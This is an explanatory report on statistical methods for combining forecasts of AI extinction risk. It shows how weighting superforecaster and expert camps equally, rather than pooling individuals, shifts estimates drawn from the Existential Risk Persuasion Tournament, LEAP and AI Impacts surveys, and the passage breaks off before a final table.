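# Weighting forecaster camps equally or pooling all individuals in estimates of AI risk

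## What it means to weight camps or individuals

Researchers often estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, such as artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction by 2100, by asking many people for forecasts and combining the answers. Studies of AI risk tend to ask superforecasters, who have a record of highly accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and AI experts, who study or build the technology. A camp is any set of respondents that an analyst treats as one unit when combining forecasts, such as all the superforecasters in a study.

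Camps are seldom the same size, so the analyst must choose how to weight them. Headcount weighting, or pooling all individuals, gives every respondent the same weight, so a camp counts in proportion to its size. Equal-camp weighting gives every camp the same total weight, divided equally among its members. When the camps disagree, the two methods can produce quite different estimates from the same answers.

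### An example with ten forecasters

Suppose ten people estimate the chance of a disaster. Eight belong to camp A and each say 1%, while the other two belong to camp B and each say 20%.

Suppose eight forecasters in camp A each put the risk at 1% and two in camp B each put it at 20%. Weighting individuals equally gives an average of (8 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 10 = 4.8%, while weighting the camps equally gives (1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.5%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in how they weight the same answers. A government that would fund precautions only above a 5% risk would fund them under the second figure but not the first. None of the ten forecasters believes the risk is close to either average.

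### Odds, log-odds and the pooling rules

Forecasts of small probabilities can be averaged, but a serious alternative is to combine them using their odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 1% to odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is −1.39 for 20% and −4.60 for 1%. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, so the step from 1% down to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 10% down to 1%.

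A pooling rule is a formula that combines many probabilities into one. The mean, called linear pooling in the technical literature, is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. The log-odds mean, called logarithmic pooling, averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The median is the middle probability when they are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two when their number is even.

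The choice of pooling rule matters little for probabilities in the middle of the scale. For reports of 30% and 80%, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an ordinary mean of 55% and a log-odds mean of 57%. Near zero, where AI extinction forecasts often fall, the rules give very different results. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), an article on forecast aggregation, gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, whose log-odds mean is about 3%. Their ordinary mean is 25% (own arithmetic), and it barely depends on how close to zero the lower forecast is.

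The correct rule depends on what the forecasts represent. Tammet and colleagues show that the mean is right when the reports describe alternative cases and only one applies, as when one of two experts has the right model of the world and nobody knows which. The log-odds mean is exact when the two sources repeat the same evidence, among other situations. If the sources instead hold independent evidence and both started from even odds, the correct rule is to multiply their odds, which combines 30% and 80% into 63%. People who forecast AI extinction probably don't fit any of these descriptions neatly, since they share many arguments and also disagree about which model applies. The log-odds mean has a modest empirical advantage. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that it typically beats the mean on real-world data, but also that the mean is simple and frequently beats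 more elaborate methods that overfit.

### The two weightings as formulas

All of these rules accept weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses a standard setup in which a pooling method takes the forecasts and one weight per expert. The weights add up to 1, and each represents that expert's quality. The weights have to be chosen separately, and both headcount and equal-camp weighting set them by counting, without measuring anyone's quality.

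Let N be the number of respondents, G the number of camps, and n_g the number of members in camp g. Then a respondent in camp g has

- headcount weight: w = 1/N
- equal-camp weight: w = 1/(G × n_g)

In the example, headcount weighting gives each person a weight of 1/10. Equal-camp weighting gives each of the eight people in the large camp 1/(2 × 8) = 1/16 and each of the two in the small camp 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4, so a member of the small camp counts four times as much as a member of the large one. The analyst chooses the number of camps, G. If a study also surveyed the general public and treated it as a third camp, each original camp's share would drop from a half to a third.

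With weights w_i and forecasts p_i, the weighted mean is the sum of w_i × p_i over all respondents. For the log-odds mean, the analyst computes L, the sum of w_i × ln(p_i/(1−p_i)), and converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). In the example, headcount weighting gives L = 0.8 × (−4.60) + 0.2 × (−1.39) = −3.95, which converts to 1.9%. Equal-camp weighting gives L = 0.5 × (−4.60) + 0.5 × (−1.39) = −2.99, which converts to 4.8%.

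A weighted median is any value with no more than half of the total weight below it and no more than half above it. When all weights are equal, this is the ordinary median.

| Pooling rule | Headcount weighting | Equal-camp weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| Log-odds mean | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Median | 1% | any value from 1% to 20% |

The headcount mean and the equal-camp log-odds mean are both 4.8%. The match is a coincidence, but it shows why readers can learn little from a published "combined estimate" unless they know both the pooling rule and the weights. A fair comparison of two weightings has to use the same pooling rule for both.

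Some forecasting projects also extremize the result, multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above 1. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It doesn't settle which weights to use, and here it widens the relative gap between the estimates they produce. With a factor of 2, the log-odds means of 1.9% and 4.8% in the example fall to about 0.04% and 0.25%, so the ratio between them rises from roughly two and a half to nearly seven.

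### Means add up across camps

For the mean there is a simple link between the camps and the whole sample. The total of all the answers is the sum of the camp totals, and each camp total is the camp's size times its mean. Dividing by N gives

headcount mean = sum over camps of (n_g/N) × (mean of camp g)

while the equal-camp mean replaces every n_g/N with 1/G. In the example the first formula reads 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, the same figure as before. The identity also holds for the log-odds mean, provided that the averaging takes place on the log-odds scale and the conversion back to a probability comes last.

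With two camps, A and B, one can subtract one formula from the other:

equal-camp mean − headcount mean = (1/2 − n_A/N) × (mean of A − mean of B)

If 80% of forecasters belong to a camp with a mean estimate of 1% and the other 20% belong to a camp with a mean of 20%, weighting the camps equally gives a mean that is (0.5 − 0.8) × (1% − 20%) = 5.7 percentage points higher than pooling all individuals. The difference is the product of the imbalance in camp sizes and the gap between the camps' means. If either is zero, both methods give the same mean. A reader who knows the size and mean of each camp can therefore calculate both results without the individual answers.

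### Medians do not

Reports on AI risk often give medians because a few extreme answers cannot move a median far. However, the camps' sizes and medians are not enough to calculate the median of all individuals, whereas their sizes and means are enough to calculate the overall mean. For example, if all five people in one camp say 1% and all three in another say 20%, the median of all eight is 1%. If two of the five say 15% instead, the camp medians are still 1% and 20%, but the median of all eight is 15%.

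The median of the merged sample must fall between the lowest and highest camp medians, because at most half of each camp's answers are below the lowest camp median and at most half are above the highest. If those medians are 1% and 20%, the range is too wide to be much help, and calculating the merged median requires the individual answers.

Equal-camp weighting can also fail to produce a single median. In the eight-and-two example, each camp holds half of the weight, so any value between 1% and 20%, such as 7%, has half of the weight below it and half above, which makes it a weighted median. The same thing happens whenever two equally weighted camps do not overlap, even if the members of each camp differ among themselves. Every value from the highest forecast in the lower camp to the lowest forecast in the upper camp is then a median. An analyst can report the midpoint, which is 10.5% here,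 or the lower end, which is 1%, but this choice is a convention and does not follow from the forecasts.

The headcount median avoids the tie in the example, but when two camps are far apart, it works much like a majority vote. If six people say 1% and four say 20%, the median is 1%. If four say 1% and six say 20%, the median jumps to 20%, while the headcount mean rises only from 8.6% to 12.4%. A study that happened to recruit a few more people from one camp could therefore report a very different median, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

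### Who the camps are, and why studies ask both

The word superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The project recruited thousands of online volunteers and each year gave the title to the most accurate 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They earned the title on near-term questions. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, gave examples such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a country would see protests.

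Much of the argument about weighting concerns the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Karger's institute ran from June to October 2022. Its experts were people who publish on a subject such as nuclear risk, biological risk or AI, or who work in industry and have a strong record on the frontier topics of their field. The tournament called them domain experts when they answered questions in their own field. That definition alone can make camps unequal in size, because only a field's specialists count as domain experts on its questions. Karger recalled that only about ten of the 80 to 100 experts who took part were nuclear experts.

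Experts and superforecasters are both asked because each group has something the other may lack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits them with "distinctive claims to knowledge", the experts through their fields and the superforecasters through their record. The original call for participants, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, proposed teaming them up to get accurate forecasts and informative reasons. A review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found it unclear whether general forecasters outperform experts in the experts' own domain.

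There is decent evidence that combining forecasts is worthwhile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that, on the 38 short-run tournament questions that had resolved, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual participants were. However, this result does not show how much weight each camp should have on a question about the year 2100.

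Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so a single combined figure still depends on whether the analyst gives equal weight to each camp or to each individual.

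Pooling all individuals treats each additional forecaster as additional evidence. This is reasonable if forecasters reach their estimates more or less independently, but much less so if the members of a camp share the same error. Weighting camps equally keeps a small camp from being outnumbered, but it also gives a camp of two people as much influence as a camp of eight.

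## The AI forecasts of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament under each weighting

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. On its questions about AI and the year 2100, weighting the camps equally gives a combined estimate 50% to 70% higher than pooling all individuals does. Most of that difference comes from the earlier decision to count only AI specialists as experts on AI.

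### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute gave 169 people 59 questions and asked each person to focus on at least 15. The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, where they revised their numbers and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments only late in the process.

The organizers borrowed much of this from the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written and unverified comparison of the tournament's 2023 report with the 2025 journal article, quotes the article on two differences: participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw each other's forecasts earlier than in many Delphi studies. The 169 participants' final forecasts were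 therefore not independent of one another.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize for it, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the others' actual answers. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

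Two of the questions concern AI risk directly. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that his team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered anything from annoyance to extinction. Both camps therefore answered the same questions, and averaging their forecasts would make little sense if they had not.

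### Who took part

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Williams gives these numbers in a post for the institute, but Hadshar swaps them in a post co-written with the institute. The swap must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which is impossible if only 80 took part. The experts' fields also add up to 80, with 32 people in AI, 15 general experts on long-run risks to humanity, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

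To find these experts, the institute wrote to organizations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The successful applicants included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers.

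The organizers acknowledged that this was not a random sample of any profession. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, reported having attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. The experts may have known the subject better, or people who already feared these risks may have been more likely to study them and to volunteer. The figures are consistent with both explanations. An analyst who gives more weight to the expert camp also gives more weight to whatever drew its members in.

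Many of the experts also left early. Readers of the report have cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and the published counts support both figures. According to the 2025 article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, so 17 of 89 superforecasters (19%) and 41 of 80 experts (51%) dropped out. The combined rate, 58 of 169, matches the roughly 34% given in the 2023 report.

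Dropout changes the headcount weights. Superforecasters were 53% of the people who started and 65% of those who finished (own arithmetic), so pooling only the finishers would give superforecasters more influence without anyone having decided that they should have it. Equal-camp weighting would give each camp half the weight in both cases, but among finishers each expert would count for almost twice as much as each superforecaster. The institute's main analyses include the forecasts of people who dropped out, so the figures below do too.

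### Combining the camp medians

Hadshar reports that the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters who answered and 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered. The median for catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among 88 superforecasters and 12% among 30 AI experts.

Equal-camp weighting gives the superforecasters' median extinction forecast (0.38%) and the AI experts' (3%) the same weight, so the mean is (0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%. Headcount weighting gives the superforecasters 88/117 (75.2%) of the weight and the AI experts 29/117 (24.8%), so the mean is 0.752 × 0.38% + 0.248 × 3% = 1.03%.

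The log-odds mean converts each probability to log-odds, averages them, and converts the result back to a probability. A probability of 0.38% has log-odds of −5.57, and 3% has log-odds of −3.48. Weighting the camps equally gives an average of −4.52, which converts to 1.07%. Weighting by headcount gives 0.752 × (−5.57) + 0.248 × (−3.48) = −5.05, which converts to 0.64%.

The table repeats the calculation for every date in the tournament. The first two columns of figures are the published medians, and the other four are this report's own calculations.

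| AI outcome | Super-forecasters | AI experts | Mean, equal-camp | Mean, headcount | Log-odds mean, equal-camp | Log-odds mean, headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.0014% | 0.0004% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.57% | 0.30% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.69% | 1.03% | 1.07% | 0.64% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.059% | 0.025% |
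| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% |

Equal-camp weighting gives a higher figure than headcount weighting in every row, because the AI experts are both the smaller camp and the more worried one. For extinction by 2100, it multiplies the estimate by 1.6 under the mean and by 1.7 under the log-odds mean. Changing the pooling rule with the weights fixed has an effect of about the same size. The equal-camp mean of 1.69% is therefore 2.7 times the headcount log-odds mean of 0.64%, but the weighting accounts for only about half of that ratio on a logarithmic scale.

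At the nearer dates, equal-camp weighting affects the mean and the log-odds mean differently. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', yet equal-camp weighting only doubles the mean. It can't raise the mean much more than that, because the superforecasters' number is so small that it adds almost nothing, and the experts' weight rises only from a quarter to a half. The log-odds mean has no such limit because it depends on the ratio between the camps' forecasts, and equal-camp weighting multiplies it by almost four.

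Whether the choice of weighting matters depends on the level of risk at which a reader would act. All four figures for extinction by 2100 lie between roughly 1 in 160 and 1 in 60. They are all high enough for a reader who thinks a risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies large precautions, and all too low for one who would act only above 5%. For a reader whose threshold is 1%, both equal-camp figures are above it, but the headcount figure is above it under the mean and below it under the log-odds mean.

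### What the individual answers add

The combined figures in the table are averages of medians, which amounts to assuming that every superforecaster answered 0.38% and every AI expert answered 3%. The individual forecasts varied much more, and averaging them gives a different result.

The tournament's data contain 163 forecasts of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, from superforecasters and from experts in every field. One analysis converted each forecast to an annual risk, the constant yearly probability that would produce that forecast over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The median annual risk was 0.0129%, which is equivalent to a 1.0% risk by 2100 (1 − 0.999871^78).

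That median excludes seven answers of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. If the 163 answers include those zeros, as the published percentages imply, restoring them would move the median three or four places down the ranked list, to 1.0% or somewhat less.

The 1.0% is close to the headcount mean of 1.03% only by coincidence, because the two figures cover different groups and use different pooling rules. The 1.03% comes from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The 163 answers behind the 1.0% also include 46 experts in fields other than AI (own arithmetic).

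Among the 163, the lowest answer above zero was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest was about 92%. The non-zero answers ranged from roughly 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to roughly 37% at the 95th (own arithmetic from the annual figures).

Because these answers are so spread out, the pooling rule matters more here than it does for the two medians. The mean annual risk among the non-zero answers was 0.12%. The conversion from annual to total risk is nonlinear, so this figure implies only that the mean of the original answers was between about 3.5% and 9%. The log-odds mean of the same answers is about 0.4%, and the median is 1.0%. All three methods weight every person equally, yet the highest result is at least eight times the lowest. This is a far larger difference than the weighting made to any estimate of extinction by 2100 in the table.

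A single answer of 0% makes the log-odds mean 0%, whatever the weights, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity. An analyst therefore has to drop such answers or replace them with a small value. Dropping all seven gives the 0.4% above, counting them as 1 in a million gives about 0.3%, and counting them as 1 in a quadrillion gives about 0.12% (own arithmetic). The choice between the two replacement values, which affects only seven people's answers, changes the result by more than the weighting does in the 2100 rows. Dropping the zeros also favours the experts' side, since it removes six of the most sceptical superforecasters and only one expert.

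The institute reports medians, and Hadshar refers readers to a passage on aggregation in the full report for the reasons. Judging by the data, one strong reason to use medians is that a single extreme forecast can dominate a mean. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked how the superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction by 2030 could have a standard deviation of 2.6 when their median was 0.0001%. The reply confirmed that the unit was percentage points and called the distribution "decidedly un-Gaussian". One answer of about 25% among 87 answers near zero would be enough to produce that standard deviation. That one answer would also account for nearly all of the camp's mean, raising it to almost 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 times the median (own arithmetic).

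Medians protect against such outliers, but the camps' medians alone are not enough to calculate the median of the two camps together. With equal-camp weighting, the combined median is the value at which the share of superforecasters below it equals the share of AI experts above it. For example, if 70% of superforecasters were below 1% and 70% of AI experts were above it, the equal-camp median would be 1%. Under headcount weighting, the superforecasters as a group count three times as much as the AI experts, so the combined median is closer to the superforecasters' own median. The published figures are enough to establish only that both combined medians lie between 0.38% and 3%. The exact values can be calculated from the individual answers, which are public.

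### How the definition of "expert" sets the weights

Superforecasters made up 53% of all participants in the tournament, so giving each camp half of the weight would lower their share by only 3 percentage points. On the AI questions they made up 75% of the respondents, and equal-camp weighting lowers their share by 25 points. The superforecasters are practically the same people in both cases, but the expert camp is smaller on the AI questions because the institute counts only 32 of the 80 experts as AI specialists, and 29 or 30 of those answered.

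For extinction by 2100, the gap between the camps is 2.62 percentage points. With 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the two weightings differ by 0.252 × 2.62, or 0.66 points. If all 80 experts had answered, their median had still been 3%, and the analyst had counted them all, the headcount mean would have been 1.63% and the equal-camp mean 1.69%, a difference of only 0.06 points.

The tournament contains a real example of this. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that, for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the superforecasters said 1% and the experts said 6%, where "experts" meant all the experts in the project. Using the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts as weights, the equal-camp mean of these figures is 3.5% and the headcount mean is 3.4%. The log-odds means are 2.5% and 2.4%. The experts' figure is six times the superforecasters', nearly as wide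 a disagreement as the one about AI, and the weighting makes almost no difference. (Later in the interview Karger gave 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction by AI. This seems to have been a slip, as the published AI medians are 3% and 0.38%.)

An analyst who pools all individuals still makes a decision about camps when choosing which experts to include. Leaving out the 46 biologists, nuclear specialists, climate scientists and generalists who answered the AI question gives each of them a weight of zero. There is a good case for excluding them, since a climate scientist may know no more about AI than a superforecaster does. But this is a judgment about who has relevant knowledge, and it changes the pooled result just as deliberate reweighting would. Equal-camp weighting is less sensitive to this choice in one way, because the expert camp keeps half of the weight whether it has 29 members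 or 75. The choice can still change the result by changing the camp's median.

Alongside the tournament, the institute also surveyed members of the public, mostly college graduates in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 was 2%. If the public counted as a third camp, the equal-camp mean would rise from 1.69% to 1.79% (own arithmetic). Under headcount weighting, the result would depend on how many members of the public the institute had paid to answer, and a large enough survey would bring it close to 2% whatever the superforecasters and experts thought.

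### Choosing whom to include within each camp

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and a little over 20 AI experts answered a follow-up survey. Hadshar reports the forecasts that this smaller group had made in the tournament itself. Their medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.225% for the superforecasters and 2% for 21 AI experts, both lower than those of the full camps. The equal-camp mean of these medians is 1.11% and the headcount mean is 0.60%. Although nobody had changed a forecast, losing 10 superforecasters and 8 AI experts reduced the equal-camp mean by about a third, almost as much as switching from equal-camp to headcount weighting does in the full sample.

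Survey respondents then estimated the risk of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Its wording on extinction was looser than the tournament's, so comparisons with the earlier figures are rough.

| Extinction risk in the follow-up group | Super-forecasters | AI experts | Mean, equal-camp | Mean, headcount |
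|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 1.11% | 0.60% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 5.0% | 3.9% |

The combined columns are again this report's own calculations, with 23 AI experts in the two lower rows. The weighting matters less as the camps' forecasts get closer together. The AI experts' median is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the second and a little over twice in the third, while the equal-camp mean exceeds the headcount mean by 85%, 64% and 28%. The relative size of the camps hardly changes between rows. The argument about weighting AI forecasts is therefore partly about when AGI will arrive, and an analyst who can fix that date has less need to choose between the methods.

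Selecting people by their scores has a much larger effect. Hadshar also gives medians for the fifth of each camp with the best reciprocal scores (16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts). For extinction by 2100, the medians are 0.088% for the superforecasters and 0.24% for the AI experts. These average 0.16% with equal camps and 0.12% by headcount (own arithmetic), about a tenth of the figures for the full camps. For catastrophe by 2100, the medians are 1.82% and 3%, which average 2.4% with equal camps and 2.1% by headcount.

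These low figures would be important if a high reciprocal score reliably indicated accuracy about the distant future, but there are reasons for caution. The figures come from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, and they did no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Karger and colleagues also report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, which lowers their reciprocal scores but doesn't show that they misjudged AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so short-run accuracy doesn't give an easy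 way to choose between them either.

The tournament also asked how people would allocate money and researchers, and the choice of weights mostly doesn't affect those results. In surveys before and after the tournament, both camps on average gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk and of 100 additional researchers, so AI comes first under any weighting of the camps. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks. In the later survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second, while the experts still put AI first, so the choice of weights could determine which risk gets the most money.

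## Expert panels and surveys: when the weighting changes the answer and when it does not

In the tournament, superforecasters outnumbered the more worried AI experts by three to one, so weighting the two camps equally instead of pooling all individuals raised the estimate of AI risk. Later studies have surveyed far more experts than superforecasters. In those studies, equal weighting gives superforecasters more influence than pooling would, which lowers the estimate where they are the less worried camp.

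### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI's capabilities and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts of the kind policymakers would be likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions, as do members of the public.

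The institute's figure for "the median expert" is the median of the experts' central forecasts. For two questions that ask respondents to divide 100% among several scenarios, it reports averages instead, because the medians might not add up to 100%. On average, for instance, experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

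Murphy and colleagues' summary of the method mentions no adjustment for the size of each profession, so the expert figure appears to use headcount weighting. Policy experts then have 35% of the weight and economists 20%. Only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which gives the staff of those companies about 6%. The superforecasters have no influence on the expert figure, since the institute reports their median separately. Anyone who wants one number for the whole panel has to choose the weights, and the superforecasters' share depends heavily on that choice (own arithmetic):

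| Group | Members | Headcount | Five equal camps | Two equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 19% | 20% | 11% |
| Industry | 76 | 19% | 20% | 11% |
| Economists | 68 | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| Policy experts | 119 | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 15% | 20% | 50% |

The last column treats all the experts as one camp, so each superforecaster counts for almost six times as much as each expert. As a group, the superforecasters get two and a half times the weight they have in the other equal-camp column.

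Headcount weights also vary slightly with how many people from each group respond. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, so superforecasters make up 17% of those two groups combined. The wave also included 1,022 members of the public, who would get 75% of the weight if all respondents were pooled.

### Questions on which the panel mostly agrees

The choice of weighting makes little difference on most LEAP questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform a highly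 skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The table below re-weights this forecast and four others. The panelists made all five between November 2025 and June 2026. The data-centre and hiring figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The last three columns are means of the camp medians, calculated for this report with the full panel's sizes as weights. The five-camp column assumes that each of the four professions has the same median as the experts overall.

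| Forecast | Experts | Super-forecasters | Headcount | Five equal camps | Two equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI | 2050 | 2047 | 2049.5 | 2049.4 | 2048.5 |
| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2029.7 | 2029.6 | 2029 |
| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 91 GW | 91 GW | 89 GW |
| Entry-level share of hires at large tech firms, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
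| Major harm event caused by AI by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

The choice of weights moves the AGI date by about a year. That is small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty, since the median expert puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Pooling the individual answers instead of the medians wouldn't change this, because the merged median has to lie between 2047 and 2050.

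The assumption about the professions is probably close enough for this purpose. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Individuals, however, differ a great deal. When asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Weighting the professions equally would barely change that disagreement, because it is within professions rather than between them.

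The two camps can also be wrong in the same direction, and then no weighting will correct the error. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress on three earlier benchmarks.

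The weighting used to matter more to LEAP's results. The institute asks panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In mid-2025 the experts' mean was 7.86 and the superforecasters' was 7.50. By spring 2026 the same people gave 8.06 and 7.89. Weighting the two camps equally instead of by headcount would have lowered the combined mean by 0.13 of a level in mid-2025 and 0.06 in spring 2026 (own arithmetic with the panel's weights).

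### Catastrophe, and what happens when the public joins

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered the kind of risk that divided forecasters in the tournament. The harm event in the last row of the table is AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, so here the superforecasters are the more worried camp. Any weighting of the two medians gives a probability above 50%.

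Adding the public, whose median was 35%, makes the weighting matter. If experts, superforecasters and the public took part in the same numbers as in Wave 2, weighting by headcount gives 42%, while weighting the three camps equally gives 56% (own arithmetic). The headline "more likely than not" is therefore true only with equal camps. The methods differ this much because the public is the largest camp and its median is the furthest from the others, and equal weighting cuts its share of the weight from three quarters to one third.

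The institute also asked panelists about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the same threshold the tournament used. It asked them to assume either slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, or rapid progress, which produces AI that can match or surpass the best humans.

| Median expert, AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
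| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question, so the estimates can't be re-weighted exactly. But the experts' figures are enough to put bounds on the effect of weighting if the superforecasters were less worried. Suppose that, for rapid progress and the year 2100, the superforecasters' median is between zero and 10%. The headcount mean must then be between 8.5% and 10%, because the superforecasters have only 15% of the weight. The mean of two equal camps can be anywhere from 5% to 10%. If the superforecaster median were 2%, for example, headcount weighting would give 8.8%, five equal camps 8.4% and two equal camps 6%.

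Weighting the two camps equally could at most halve the experts' 10% estimate. That estimate is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Readers deciding how worried to be would therefore gain more from judging how fast AI will advance than from choosing how to weight the camps.

### Merging a large survey with a small group of superforecasters

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, and the imbalance in them is much larger. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at frontier AI companies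 are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less at these venues.

In the main question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Answers varied widely, with a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th percentile of 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

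Suppose an analyst merges these 1,580 researchers with the tournament's 88 superforecasters, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Counting each person equally would give the superforecasters 5% of the weight. The results below are this report's own calculations and again combine the camp medians.

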